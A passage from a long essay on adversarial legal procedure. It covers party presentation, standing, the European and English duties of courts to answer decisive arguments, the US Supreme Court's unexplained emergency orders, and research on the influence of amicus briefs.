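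Rory Little, in *Party presentation*, a column about Sweeney's case for SCOTUSblog, adds that the Constitution extends the judicial power to "all" federal questions, with no exception for those the parties overlook. That doesn't prove much, because having the power to decide a question doesn't settle when to use it. Little's other argument is better. The rules of criminal procedure let judges consider a plain error that nobody brought to their attention. Ginsburg's answer in *Greenlaw* was that the Supreme Court had corrected such errors only to help a defendant who had himself asked for review. But Sweeney had asked for review, and the Fourth Circuit was trying to help him. (His was a separate challenge to a state conviction, to which that particular rule doesn't directly apply.)

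The opinion in Sweeney's case is four pages long and doesn't discuss any of this. Little finds that disturbing in a decision that might keep someone in prison for life. The Supreme Court also decided the case without oral argument, on a petition, a brief opposing it and a reply.

The justices themselves don't follow the principle very strictly. *The Limits of Advocacy* (2009), by law professor Amanda Frost, lists several landmark decisions that rested on grounds the parties had never raised. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), for example, neither side challenged the old doctrine that let federal courts develop their own common law, and the Supreme Court abolished it anyway. The Harvard Law Review's *Perttu v. Richards*, an essay on a more recent case, adds *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which barred state courts from using evidence that police had seized illegally. Mapp's lawyer had expressly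 declined to ask for that rule, though the American Civil Liberties Union had requested it in a three-sentence paragraph. The essay also notes that *Sineneng-Smith* itself departed from the parties' arguments, because both sides had devoted their briefs to free speech and the government had given party presentation one short paragraph.

A strict rule would also bind judges to mistakes that both sides make. In an 1865 case that Ginsburg cites, the claimants appealed because they thought their award was too small. An earlier decision made clear that they were entitled to nothing, but their opponents hadn't appealed, so they kept the money. This seems tolerable between two private parties, one of whom could have appealed. It is harder to accept when the ruling will be a precedent for people who had no part in the case. If the justices had kept to the parties' arguments in *Erie*, they would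 have left a doctrine they thought unlawful in place throughout the country until somebody challenged it. Frost defends what she calls judicial issue creation on similar grounds, as part of a court's duty to say what the law is.

Lawyers also differ in skill and resources, as Little points out, and under a strict rule the client suffers for what a weak lawyer leaves out. Courts already make allowances for people who have no lawyer, but fewer for people who have a bad one.

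The Supreme Court's justices argued about the principle in *Perttu v. Richards* (2025). Kyle Richards, a prisoner, accused a prison manager, Thomas Perttu, of sexual abuse and of destroying the forms prisoners used to complain about it. A statute requires prisoners to use a prison's complaint procedure before they sue, unless officials have blocked them from using it. Richards claimed a constitutional right to have a jury decide whether Perttu had blocked him. Five justices agreed that a jury should decide, but they based this right on the statute rather than the Constitution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the other four, objected that neither party had ever presented that theory. Chief Justice Roberts replied that outsiders' briefs had covered the question fully and that it depended on the same precedents the parties had discussed.

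The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as a small departure, because Richards's brief mentioned the courts' "usual practice", on which the statutory argument depends, at least seven times. That seems right. Still, Perttu's lawyers had less reason to rebut at length an argument that Richards hadn't adopted, so Roberts may have seen a weaker reply than if Richards had made the argument himself.

### Asking the parties first

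Few of these critics want judges to rule on points the parties had no chance to address. Little, for example, thinks the Fourth Circuit should have asked Maryland to respond before it ordered a new trial. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Greenlaw*, accepted that opposing briefs improve appellate decisions but thought the remedy for a missing argument was to ask for another brief. On this middle view, a court may raise a point that both sides missed if it asks them to brief it before ruling.

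The Supreme Court asks for further briefs fairly often. Ginsburg attached a list of occasions between 2015 and 2020 to the Court's opinion in Sineneng-Smith's case. Most of the requests concerned whether the Court should be hearing the case at all, whether a narrower ground was available, or what to make of something the parties had already argued. Twice the justices asked about a constitutional question that the parties had not directly put to them, but Ginsburg stressed that the parties had raised the issue in the lower courts both times.

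The practice decided the outcome of the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). In October 2025 President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers around Chicago. He relied on a statute that allows this when a president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The trial judge, who blocked the deployment, read "regular forces" as the military. But according to Justice Alito, both sides had agreed in the lower courts that the phrase meant civilian officers, and Illinois had declined to defend the judge's reading on appeal. A law professor raised that reading again in an outside brief. The justices then ordered both sides to address it, and Illinois changed its position and won. The majority reasoned that if the phrase means the military, the President can use the statute only where the military could lawfully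 enforce the law, which is rare.

Alito protested that the Court had revived an argument which Illinois had given up "three times over". He would have assumed that the parties were right about the phrase and decided the rest of the case on that basis. This is a good answer to the worry about precedent, because a court's assumption doesn't bind anyone in later cases. But it would have let the deployment go ahead, as Alito wanted, on a reading that six justices thought was probably wrong.

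In *January's criminal law arguments*, Little contrasts this dissent with Alito's in *Greenlaw*, which defended exceptions to party presentation in a case where the exception meant 15 more years for the defendant. In 2025 the majority did roughly what Alito had recommended in 2008 when it asked for briefs before ruling. The cases differ in that the *Greenlaw* prosecutors had said all along that the sentence was too low, while Illinois had expressly adopted the other side's reading. I doubt this is enough to explain the change in Alito's position, because the *Greenlaw* prosecutors had also deliberately chosen not to appeal.

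One difficulty with asking for briefs on a point is that it hints at what the judges think, and the party the point favours will naturally take the hint, as Sineneng-Smith's lawyer and Illinois did. The opponent can still attack the argument, which matters most for the reasons the judges eventually write. A more practical difficulty is that judges may ask about one step and then take another. In the Illinois case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the majority about "regular forces", but the majority also suggested that guarding federal buildings might not count as executing the laws. Kavanaugh would have wanted further briefs, and perhaps a hearing, before going that far. He pointed out that this reasoning might stop a president from calling in the Guard to protect a courthouse from a mob.

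A rushed case makes it harder for judges to decide whether to go beyond the parties' arguments. *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court*, a comment by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, observes that judges have less guidance when they do so, but that the parties are also more likely to have missed something. Both are reasons to allow a few more days for another brief.

A late request for a brief might not have helped Greenlaw much. Alito thought some errors were so plain that nothing the defendant could say would change the result, and this was probably one of them. Greenlaw needed a warning while he could still drop his appeal. But in most cases, asking for a brief seems clearly better than ruling without warning or ignoring a serious mistake. *Sineneng-Smith* suggests that the court should put the question to the parties themselves and not give outsiders the larger share of the hearing.

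### Does an injury make someone argue well?

Party presentation assumes that the parties will argue hard, and standing is supposed to make that likely. The best-known statement of this idea is in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, and voters in its growing cities complained that their votes counted for less than rural ones. Justice William Brennan wrote that the essential question about standing was whether the voters had a personal stake that would ensure "concrete adverseness which sharpens the presentation of issues". He thought judges depend on that presentation when a constitutional question is difficult.

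The argument in *Baker* was good, but probably not because of the size of anyone's injury. Each voter's stake was one diluted vote, hardly worth a day of a lawyer's fees. The lawyers who argued for the voters before the Supreme Court included Archibald Cox, who represented the federal government, which was not a party to the case. People plausibly do work harder when they have something to lose. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, for example, search for evidence because their pay depends on the result.

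People who sue on principle are an awkward case for Brennan's theory. Louis Jaffe, a Harvard law professor, called them "ideological plaintiffs" in 1968, and argued that anyone who pays for a lawsuit without hoping to profit from it must care a good deal about winning. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop Walt Disney's company from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in the Californian mountains. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled by 4–3 that the club's long-standing interest in conservation did not entitle it to sue unless it claimed that its own members would be harmed. The club then amended its complaint to mention members who used the valley, and the suit went on, though the change seems unlikely to have improved the club's arguments.

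However, an injured person can show what a rule does in practice, while a campaigner may prefer a sweeping victory to one that would meet an injured person's needs. Justice Clarence Thomas, agreeing with the result in Sineneng-Smith's case, complained that overbreadth arguments let people win by relying on strangers' rights. Normally, a litigant can rely on someone else's rights only if the two have a close relationship and something keeps that person from going to court. Sineneng-Smith had no such relationship with the clergy or the grandmothers. The organisations that spoke for some of these people had developed the argument and may well have been its best advocates, although they had no case of their own before the court.

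Suits between friends are a much better reason to insist on adversaries. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent controls allowed. The landlord replied that the controls were unconstitutional, and the trial judge agreed. It then emerged that the tenant had sued under a false name at the landlord's request. He had never met the lawyer who appeared for him, and he learned from a newspaper how much money he was claiming. The Supreme Court threw the case out and called an "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights" essential to the judicial process, in a passage that Pohlman quotes. On paper the tenant had an injury, since he had paid too much rent, but he had no wish to win. The case of the leaking roof has the same problem, because neither the homeowner nor the builder had a reason to mention the neighbour's cellar.

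### When the government agrees with its opponent

In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the government caused the injury but left others to defend the law behind it. Edith Windsor's wife, Thea Spyer, died in 2009 and left Windsor her estate. Windsor had to pay $363,053 in tax that the widow of a man would not have owed, because a federal law defined marriage as between a man and a woman. She sued for a refund. The Obama administration decided that the law was unconstitutional and stopped defending it, but kept enforcing it and refused to pay her back. A group of leaders in the House of Representatives hired lawyers to defend the law. Windsor won in the lower courts, and the government appealed rulings that it thought were right.

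Five justices held that they could decide the case. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the government still had a stake because it had not paid Windsor the money the lower court had ordered it to pay. He conceded that a court might have good reasons not to hear an appeal when the main parties agree, but thought that the "sharp adversarial presentation" from the House's lawyers answered those concerns. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that there was nothing left to decide, since Windsor and the government both wanted the Supreme Court to uphold the lower court's ruling.

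Whether Kennedy or Scalia was right depends on what standing is for. If it exists to ensure that judges hear both sides properly, Kennedy's answer is sensible, because the House's lawyers wanted to win and had the means to argue. Scalia thought that judges have authority to interpret the Constitution only when they must do so to settle a dispute between the parties. On that view, good briefs can't make up for the lack of a dispute.

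On the same day, the Supreme Court turned away a group that had shown at least as much determination. California officials had refused to defend Proposition 8, a ballot measure banning same-sex marriage, so its sponsors had defended it through a full trial and an appeal. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), five justices held that the sponsors had no standing to appeal because the ruling against the measure didn't injure them personally. There was no unpaid tax refund to keep the case alive, so the trial judge's ruling stood.

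Party presentation mainly protects one of the five conditions, the opponent's chance to reply, but only if judges ask the parties for argument before ruling on points the judges raised themselves. Standing and the rule against friendly suits bear on the opponent's motive. Standing keeps out people with nothing to lose, and the rule against friendly suits keeps out people who don't want to win, but neither ensures that the opponent has a competent lawyer.

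Standing rules can also leave a decision with no one able to challenge it. In 1974 a group of military reservists opposed to the Vietnam War argued that members of Congress could not constitutionally hold commissions in the reserves. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, because any harm fell equally on every citizen. The justices recognised that this might mean nobody could ever bring the case, but did not consider that a reason to allow it.

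## Does a court have to answer the arguments put to it?

Party presentation and standing help bring a motivated opponent before the judge, but neither rule obliges the judge to reply to the opponent's arguments. Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented a bar in Madrid since 1960. In 1988 his landlord sued to evict him, claiming that he had sublet without permission by letting another firm install gaming machines there in return for half the takings. Ruiz Torija denied subletting and added in his written defence that the landlord had sued too late. The time limit was fifteen years, and he said he had been free to keep juke-boxes, bar football and similar machines for twenty-eight. The trial judge rejected the landlord's claim without considering the time limit. The appeal judges reversed that decision and explained why the arrangement counted as subletting, but never mentioned the time limit.

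The appeal judges had heard Ruiz Torija's argument, in that it was before them in writing, and they had given reasons for their decision, but they hadn't answered the argument. A court can hear an argument without giving any reasons, as a jury does, or give reasons that don't address an argument that might have won the case. Legal systems differ considerably in how far they require courts to answer such arguments.

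### Decisive arguments in Europe

Ruiz Torija took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for him by eight votes to one in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). The European judges read the European Convention on Human Rights' guarantee of a fair hearing as requiring courts to give reasons, though not a detailed answer to every argument. But Ruiz Torija had argued clearly, with supporting evidence, that the landlord sued too late, and if he was right the landlord had to lose. The Spanish judges' finding that he had sublet did not implicitly reject this argument, because whether a tenant broke the lease and whether the landlord sued in time are separate questions. The argument therefore needed "a specific and express reply". Without one, nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had dismissed it or overlooked it.

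The Spanish government had replied that the argument was hopeless. Gaming machines had been illegal in Spanish bars until 1977, eleven years before the suit, and the government considered the juke-boxes irrelevant. The European judges declined to decide whether the argument was good. They noted only that the trial judge had let Ruiz Torija present evidence for it, which suggested it was not absurd.

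The European Court of Human Rights went further on the same day in *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994). A Japanese watch company wanted Spain to cancel Rita Hiro Balani's trade mark, which included the word "Orient". One of her defences was that she owned an older Spanish mark with the same word. Spain's Supreme Court rejected two of her other arguments but ignored that one. It had rejected the same argument a year earlier, in another case between the same parties, because the older mark covered imitation articles and not watches. The European Court held that she was still entitled to a reply.

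Judge Rudolf Bernhardt, who dissented in both cases, thought that a court hardly needed to give an express answer to a question it had already answered. He has a point if the purpose of a reply is to tell the loser why she lost, since Hiro Balani could have guessed the reason. But writing a reply also makes the judges check that the old answer fits the new case, and outsiders can then check the reply.

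The European judges refused to speculate about what would have happened if the Spanish courts had considered the missing arguments. They awarded costs but no damages (Ruiz Torija got one million of the 2.5 million pesetas he claimed), and they had no power to give him back his bar. The rule also requires only that a court give an answer, even if it is a poor one. The Seventh Circuit's bare reliance on precedent in Patrick Thompson's case would probably have satisfied the European judges.

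### England and the United States

Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, explains that English judges must give reasons mainly so that the losing party knows why they lost and can consider whether to appeal. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick Ltd* (2002). According to the case summary *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, a judge must state the issues vital to the conclusion and explain how he resolved them. This resembles the European rule, but it starts from the judge's conclusion rather than the loser's argument.

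English appeal courts can order a new trial when a judge fails to answer the parties' arguments. Estates Gazette reports a property dispute in which the judge regarded all the witnesses as honest but didn't explain why he preferred one side's case. He also failed to address whether that side had exclusive possession of the land. The appeal judges sent the case back for retrial.

A new trial is expensive for the parties too, so losing lawyers should first ask the judge for fuller reasons, as the Court of Appeal reminded them in 2025. Schmitt (2025) remarks in *The Dekagram* that losing lawyers must now give the judge two chances to get the judgment right. The practice saves money, but a judge who explains a decision after announcing it has a motive to defend it.

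Federal appeal courts in the United States have no general duty to give reasons. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, lets its judges uphold a decision without an opinion if they think an opinion would have no value as precedent. In *Taylor v. McKeithen* (1972), the Supreme Court said that appeal courts should have wide latitude over whether and how to write opinions.

Yet in *Taylor* itself, the justices sent the case back. The Fifth Circuit had overturned a trial judge's plan for Louisiana's legislative districts without an opinion, and the justices wanted to know its reasoning before they went any further. When appeal judges overturn a decision without explanation, no court has given reasons for the result, whereas a loser whose appeal is rejected that way at least has the trial judge's reasons, even if nobody has answered the criticisms of them.

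### Unexplained orders of the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court now often does what the Fifth Circuit did in *Taylor*. A party can ask it for a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling while the appeal continues. The justices usually decide these requests on short briefs and without a hearing. They often announce the result without giving reasons or saying how each of them voted (Congressional Research Service, *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"*, 2026). Critics call this the shadow docket, while defenders prefer "interim" or "emergency" docket. The orders are temporary in theory, but in a lawsuit over a deportation or an election, there may be little left for the courts to decide by the time the appeal ends.

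In April 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, ordered the government not to deport people to countries they had no connection with unless it first let them argue that they might face torture there. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended his order that June in *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.* (2025). The majority's one-paragraph order gave no reasons, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a long dissent. Murphy had issued a separate order protecting eight men whom the government was trying to send to South Sudan, and he concluded that it was still in force. Ten days later the justices told him he was wrong, with a short explanation, and the government soon sent the men to South Sudan. NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* cites the case as an example of the uncertainty that unexplained orders create.

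The same case returned in 2026, after Murphy had given final judgment against the government. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 September, the justices suspended his judgment, again without reasons, and agreed to hear the case in December. They set three questions and invited the government to add any others it thought appropriate. This was odd, because the Court had criticized the Ninth Circuit for choosing the questions in Evelyn Sineneng-Smith's appeal. Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and a leading critic of these orders, had thought the justices were making a habit of explaining themselves. In *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About "D.V.D. III"* (2026), he treats the September order as a break with that habit.

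Counts of the emergency docket depend on what people include. *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026) lists 136 applications to the full Court between October 2024 and October 2025. The justices refused all 81 that were either requests to stop an execution or second attempts after one justice had refused. They sent six of the other 55 to oral argument and granted 49% of the rest, up from 23% a year earlier. Written opinions accompanied 31% of these applications, compared with 23% the year before and almost none in 2015–17. The majority's opinions and orders averaged 732 words, and the dissents averaged 2,731.

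For the same term, ProPublica counted 63 emergency decisions and 56 signed decisions in argued cases, the first time in its two decades of data that emergency decisions outnumbered the others. Only 17% of the justices' votes in the emergency decisions it studied were on the public record. Vladeck's totals are higher because he includes executions and repeat requests. In *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026), he counts 140 rulings and 31 grants in the 2024–25 term, and 133 rulings and 21 grants in the next. Five years earlier, the averages were closer to 70 rulings and eight to ten grants.

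The Court explained its decisions more often when they favoured the Trump administration. A Reuters analysis from October 2025, carried in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US Supreme Court expands its 'emergency' docket*, found at least some rationale in 14 of 21 such decisions. Davis's 31% also covers refusals, which leave the lower court's ruling and its reasons in place. The 7 unexplained decisions out of 21 are therefore more worrying than Davis's figure, because in most of them the justices suspended a reasoned ruling without giving reasons of their own.

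### Why the justices don't explain

Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have both defended brevity by arguing that a written opinion may have a "lock-in effect". Justices who commit to a view of the law in a hurry may find it hard to change their minds after full argument. SCOTUSblog reports that Barrett told an interviewer the justices might be writing "sooner than we want to be or with less information". The worry is reasonable, and Fuller would have recognised it as the danger of settling on a theory too soon.

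The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) replies that the justices could simply label their reasons as preliminary. That seems right, though judges may not be much better than other people at abandoning a view they have published. A stronger reply is that the orders already bind lower courts, which must follow an emergency decision to the extent that it shows how the Supreme Court is likely to rule. In August 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch rebuked a trial judge for failing to do so. When the justices leave out their reasons to stay free to change their minds, lower judges have to guess what to follow.

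Other people also guess at a court's reasons when it gives none. Root (2025) compares two orders that favoured presidential control of federal agencies. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, the justices gave reasons for letting the President remove members of two independent agencies. In *McMahon v. New York*, they gave none for letting him dismiss staff at the Department of Education. The Education Secretary, Linda McMahon, then announced that the Court had confirmed the President's "ultimate authority" over the matter. The Brennan Center thinks the Court almost certainly did not decide the case on that basis, since most of the legal issues were procedural. But the Court had written no opinion that anyone could quote to correct her.

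At an event that NewsNation covered, the lawyer Kannon Shanmugam suggested that the justices may also be silent because getting several of them to agree on reasons takes time. Shapiro, in *When the majority disagrees on the shadow docket*, suspects that in some cases they never agreed. Of seven applications that the Trump administration filed before May 2025, the justices decided six within five days of receiving all the briefs, and they gave at least a little explanation in six of the seven. They took between nine and 28 days to decide each of the next nine, and explained only three. If haste caused the silence, the slower decisions should have had more explanation. The Court is busy in June, at the end of its year, but two of the longest delays ended well after the justices had finished their other opinions. Sixteen cases can't prove what went on in private, and the later disputes may have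 been harder, but the timing fits disagreement better than haste.

Few critics want an opinion for every application. Vladeck accepts that the justices can't write in most cases, and asks for a brief rationale whenever they grant relief. A bill before Congress, the Shadow Docket Sunlight Act, would require the justices to publish written reasons and their votes for many of these orders. It wouldn't require them to answer the arguments put to them, so they could comply with a paragraph about harm to the government that doesn't address the dissent's best argument.

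### Borrowed words

The justices do write at length in argued cases, and political scientists have tried to measure how much of that writing comes from the parties. Pamela Corley (2008), in *The Supreme Court and Opinion Content*, used plagiarism-detection software to find passages that majority opinions shared with the parties' briefs. She found that the justices borrowed more from better briefs and from briefs whose position suited their ideology.

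Morgan Hazelton and Rachael Hinkle worked on a much larger scale in *Persuading the Supreme Court* (2022). They analysed the text of more than 25,000 briefs from 1984 to 2015 and the Court's opinions, and interviewed former clerks and lawyers who had written briefs. They concluded that parties with more resources probably benefit both because their experienced lawyers write excellent briefs and because the justices already know those lawyers' reputations. If reputation matters, an unknown lawyer with an equally good argument has less chance of getting the justices' attention. A duty to answer would help that lawyer most, because it would apply to an argument regardless of who made it.

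Shared text is a poor sign that a judge has weighed an argument. If someone ran Corley's software on the opinion in Thompson's case, it would find the wording of Section 1014, which both sides quoted and any judge would have had to quote. It might also find phrases that Chief Justice Roberts took from the government's brief in order to reject them. The results would not show whether he had thought hard about the statutes that Thompson's lawyers listed or had a clerk copy them in. A judge who spent a week on an argument and answered it in her own words might score close to zero. The software shows that somebody in the judge's office used the brief, but checking whether the judge answered it requires listing the brief's serious arguments and looking for a reply to each.

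### When people think harder because they must explain

Judges might also reason better because they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists call this accountability. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it and found that it improves thinking only under particular conditions. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming a judgment, that they must justify it, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how they reasoned than in which answer they give.

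People tend to drift towards their audience's view when they know what it is. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they did.

An experiment Tetlock published in 1983 shows why the timing matters. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. This bias disappeared when participants were told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they were told afterwards, presumably because they had already formed their impressions.

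Trial judges in England come fairly close to the favourable conditions. They know from the start that they must give reasons, and they don't usually know which appeal judges will read them. Asking for fuller reasons after judgment is much less promising, since by then the judge is committed. Supreme Court justices who can decide an emergency application without writing don't expect to have to explain their votes, and requiring an explanation after they had voted would do little to improve their thinking. A rule announced in advance, such as the one in the Sunlight Act, might do better. These conclusions are partly guesswork, because the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers rather than professional judges with years of practice.

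Accountability can also make some errors worse. Lerner and Tetlock discuss experiments in which people made a prediction from one useful fact and several irrelevant ones. Those who expected to justify their answers paid more attention to the irrelevant facts, perhaps because ignoring anything seemed hard to defend. A judge who had to answer every argument might do the same. This risk is a reason, in addition to saving time, to limit the duty to arguments that could change the result, as the European judges did.

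### Reasons for silence

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why judges might be wary of giving reasons. A reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a judge evicts Ruiz Torija because another firm owned the gaming machines and shared the takings, she has given a reason for evicting a café owner who has a vending machine on the same terms. She may later find a difference between the cases, but she owes an explanation if she treats them differently. Schauer saw this commitment as both the discipline in giving reasons and the drawback, because the judge makes it before she has seen the other cases. He also thought that giving reasons shows respect, since it treats the losing party as someone to persuade and not just to command.

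The lock-in argument is a version of Schauer's point about the drawbacks of giving reasons. It is strongest when the judges know little and will soon face the same question again, and weakest when the order itself will settle matters for the people involved.

Mathilde Cohen's *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015) went further, arguing that giving reasons can conflict with sincerity, efficiency and the guidance that courts owe to others. To see the conflict with sincerity, suppose three judges agree that a landlord should lose, one because he sued too late, one because the machines were lawful and one because he acted in bad faith. If they must publish a single explanation, they may settle on vague wording that none of them believes. Giving no explanation would be more honest and would not mislead the next court.

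If Shapiro is right about the slow emergency orders, Cohen's argument offers the justices some defence. But as Shapiro points out, they can each write separately, and three candid paragraphs would tell the parties more than an order without reasons. Shapiro also thinks that justices who can't agree on why a lower court was wrong should hesitate before suspending its order. That is persuasive for most cases, though in a real emergency a majority might be right to act before it could agree on why.

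A more radical objection is that judicial reasons are usually rationalisations, so it hardly matters whether judges publish them. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he decided cases by hunch and supplied the logic afterwards. Mercier and Sperber's work in psychology suggests that his colleagues did the same but were less candid about it.

Yet reasons can be good even if they played no part in the decision. A reader can look up the eleven provisions in Roberts's opinion and check whether they use the word "misleading", regardless of why he first favoured Thompson. Judges also report that they sometimes change the result they had in mind because the opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't find acceptable reasons for that result. It is hard to know how often this happens. Where the precedents would support either side, a skilful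 judge can probably find acceptable reasons for almost any result.

In those cases, a duty to answer requires more of a judge than a duty to give reasons. A judge who is rationalising can discuss only the points that suit her, but under a duty to answer, the party she rules against chooses some of the points she must address. The appeal judges in Madrid explained why the gaming machines amounted to subletting. To evict Ruiz Torija under the European rule, they would also have had to explain why his landlord had not sued too late.

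## Do briefs from outsiders widen the argument or distort it?

Eusebio Ruiz Torija could demand an answer to his argument because he was a party to the case. Most people affected by a court's ruling are not parties, and they usually address the judges through an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, a written argument from someone outside the case. Paul Collins notes in *Friends of the Court* that these briefs are not neutral, and most urge the court to rule for one side.

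The US Supreme Court lets almost anyone file an outsider's brief, according to McKee's *Which Supreme Court cases are actually important?*, though the filer must pay for a lawyer and for printing in the Court's booklet format. Federal appeals courts are stricter and require private groups to get either the parties' consent or the judges' permission.

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) counts the amicus briefs in all 6,141 cases that the Court heard and decided between the 1946 and 1995 terms. The number rose from 531 in the first decade to 4,907 in the last, and the share of cases with at least one rose from 23% to 85%. *Amicus Curiae at the Supreme Court* (Franze and Anderson, 2020) reports more than 8,000 over the ten terms ending with 2019–20, in 96% of argued cases. According to Above the Law (2021), groups filed almost 940 briefs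 in 58 cases in the 2020–21 term, or about 16 per case. A few famous cases raise that average. McKee puts the typical number in recent terms at 10 to 14, while *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), about whether a town could punish homeless people for sleeping outdoors, drew 110.

Outsiders also file briefs earlier, when the justices are choosing which cases to hear. Of the cases argued in the 2024–25 term, 68% had attracted at least one such brief at that stage, up from 44% a decade before, according to the blog post *Want cert?* (2025).

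### What outsiders can add

In the case of the leaking roof, an amicus brief would let the neighbour tell the judge about his flooded cellar himself, if he heard about the case in time and could afford a lawyer. Outsiders can also make arguments that the parties have given up, as a law professor did in the dispute over the Illinois National Guard.

Outsiders may know things that neither the parties nor the judges know. Myriad Genetics held patents on two human genes linked to breast cancer, and the courts had to decide whether DNA isolated from the body was still a product of nature. Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, filed a brief supporting neither side. He explained that DNA fragments like those Myriad claimed to have created occur naturally in the body, contrary to what a judge on the lower court had assumed. Justice Stephen Breyer brought up the brief at the hearing in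 2013, and the Supreme Court then ruled unanimously that isolating a natural piece of DNA doesn't make it patentable. The opinion doesn't rely on Lander's brief, so it is hard to say how much difference it made.

The effect of an outside brief is much easier to see in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Barbara Grutter, a white applicant whom the University of Michigan's law school had rejected, challenged its practice of considering race in admissions. A group of retired military officers and defence officials filed a brief about how the armed forces choose their officers. They described severe racial conflict during the Vietnam War, when few officers were Black, and said that the service academies now considered race to avoid a repeat. The federal government, which ran those academies, opposed the law school and didn't discuss the academies in its own brief. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted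 the officers in the majority opinion upholding the school's policy. She agreed with them that it was only "a small step" from the military to other selective institutions, and she mentioned their brief again when she announced the decision in court.

### Do the briefs change results?

Kearney and Merrill tested three ideas about how justices might respond to the briefs. Justices might learn from them, or ignore them because they vote according to their politics. They might also treat the briefs as a kind of opinion poll, in which case they would need only the covers to see which side each organisation supported.

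The petitioner, the side that asked the Supreme Court for review, won 60% of the cases that had no amicus briefs. Its success rate was almost the same when briefs supported it, but slightly less than 53% when they supported the respondent, the other side. Kearney and Merrill suggest that respondents have more to gain from outside help because they more often have inexperienced lawyers. When only one side had support, that side did better than usual with one or two briefs, but three or more made little difference, which is not what one would expect if the justices were counting each side's supporters.

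Kearney and Merrill cautiously conclude that the justices learn from the briefs, but some of their evidence is fragile. When they accounted separately for four regular filers, the advantage of having one or two unopposed briefs was no longer statistically significant. The most successful of the four was the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. The petitioner's success rate was 17 percentage points above normal when the Solicitor General supported the petitioner and 26 points below normal when the Solicitor General opposed the petitioner. Excellent briefs may explain this, but the Solicitor General may also be good at choosing the side that would have won anyway. All the research on success rates has this problem, because strong cases attract more supporting briefs.

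Collins's book *Friends of the Supreme Court* (2008) found that the side with more amici was more likely to win, other things being equal, and that justices were more likely to write separate opinions in cases with more briefs. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) doubted that all amici count equally, and measured groups' power by their connections with each other. They found that well-connected supporters mattered mainly when the two sides had similar numbers of briefs.

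More recent figures fit the idea of an opinion poll better. *Curating Amicus Coalitions* (Feldman, 2026) covers cases from the three terms beginning in 2022. In cases with at least 21 briefs in total, the side with more briefs won 81% of the time, compared with 59% in other cases. But only 32 cases had that many briefs, and a lead of 11 or more did not reliably predict victory. The success rates also don't adjust for the petitioner's usual advantage or the justices' politics.

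None of this shows how the briefs affect the Court's reasons. The justices cited amicus briefs in 65% of cases in the 2019–20 term, by Franze and Anderson's count. Yet Kearney and Merrill found that the briefs the Court cited were on the winning side about as often as any others. Feldman found in *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions* that opinions over ten terms cited 103 briefs by scholars. Six of those briefs, signed by 838 scholars, were cited in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion. Feldman warns that justices may cite scholars to support conclusions they have already reached.

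In 2015 Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner used plagiarism-detection software to compare amicus briefs with majority opinions, as Corley had done earlier with the parties' briefs. The opinions shared more language with briefs that were well argued, and also with briefs that repeated what other documents in the case had said. The second finding fits poorly with the theory that amici matter because they supply something new, although shared wording is only a rough sign of influence.

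### Facts that nobody has tested

A trial witness can expect questions from the other side's lawyer, but an amicus brief can make a factual claim to the Supreme Court without anyone having questioned the person behind it. Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor, examined the results in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014). In a 2011 case about background checks on government contractors, Justice Samuel Alito cited a brief for the claim that more than 88% of American companies check their employees' backgrounds. The brief gave no source. In a 2013 copyright case, Justice Stephen Breyer relied on a brief for the claim that American libraries held at least 200 million books published abroad, a figure that Larsen traced to a blog. Both figures may be right, and neither was essential to the result, but a trial judge would have expected someone to explain where they came from.

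The parties can challenge such claims in their own briefs, but their space is limited. The Supreme Court allows a petitioner 6,000 words for a reply and most private amici 8,000 words each. A petitioner facing fourteen hostile outside briefs may have up to 112,000 words to answer, plus the respondent's brief. Most will sensibly concentrate on the respondent, so a false statistic in an amicus brief can reach an opinion unchallenged. The justices have no duty to answer an amicus either, so a good objection may get no reply.

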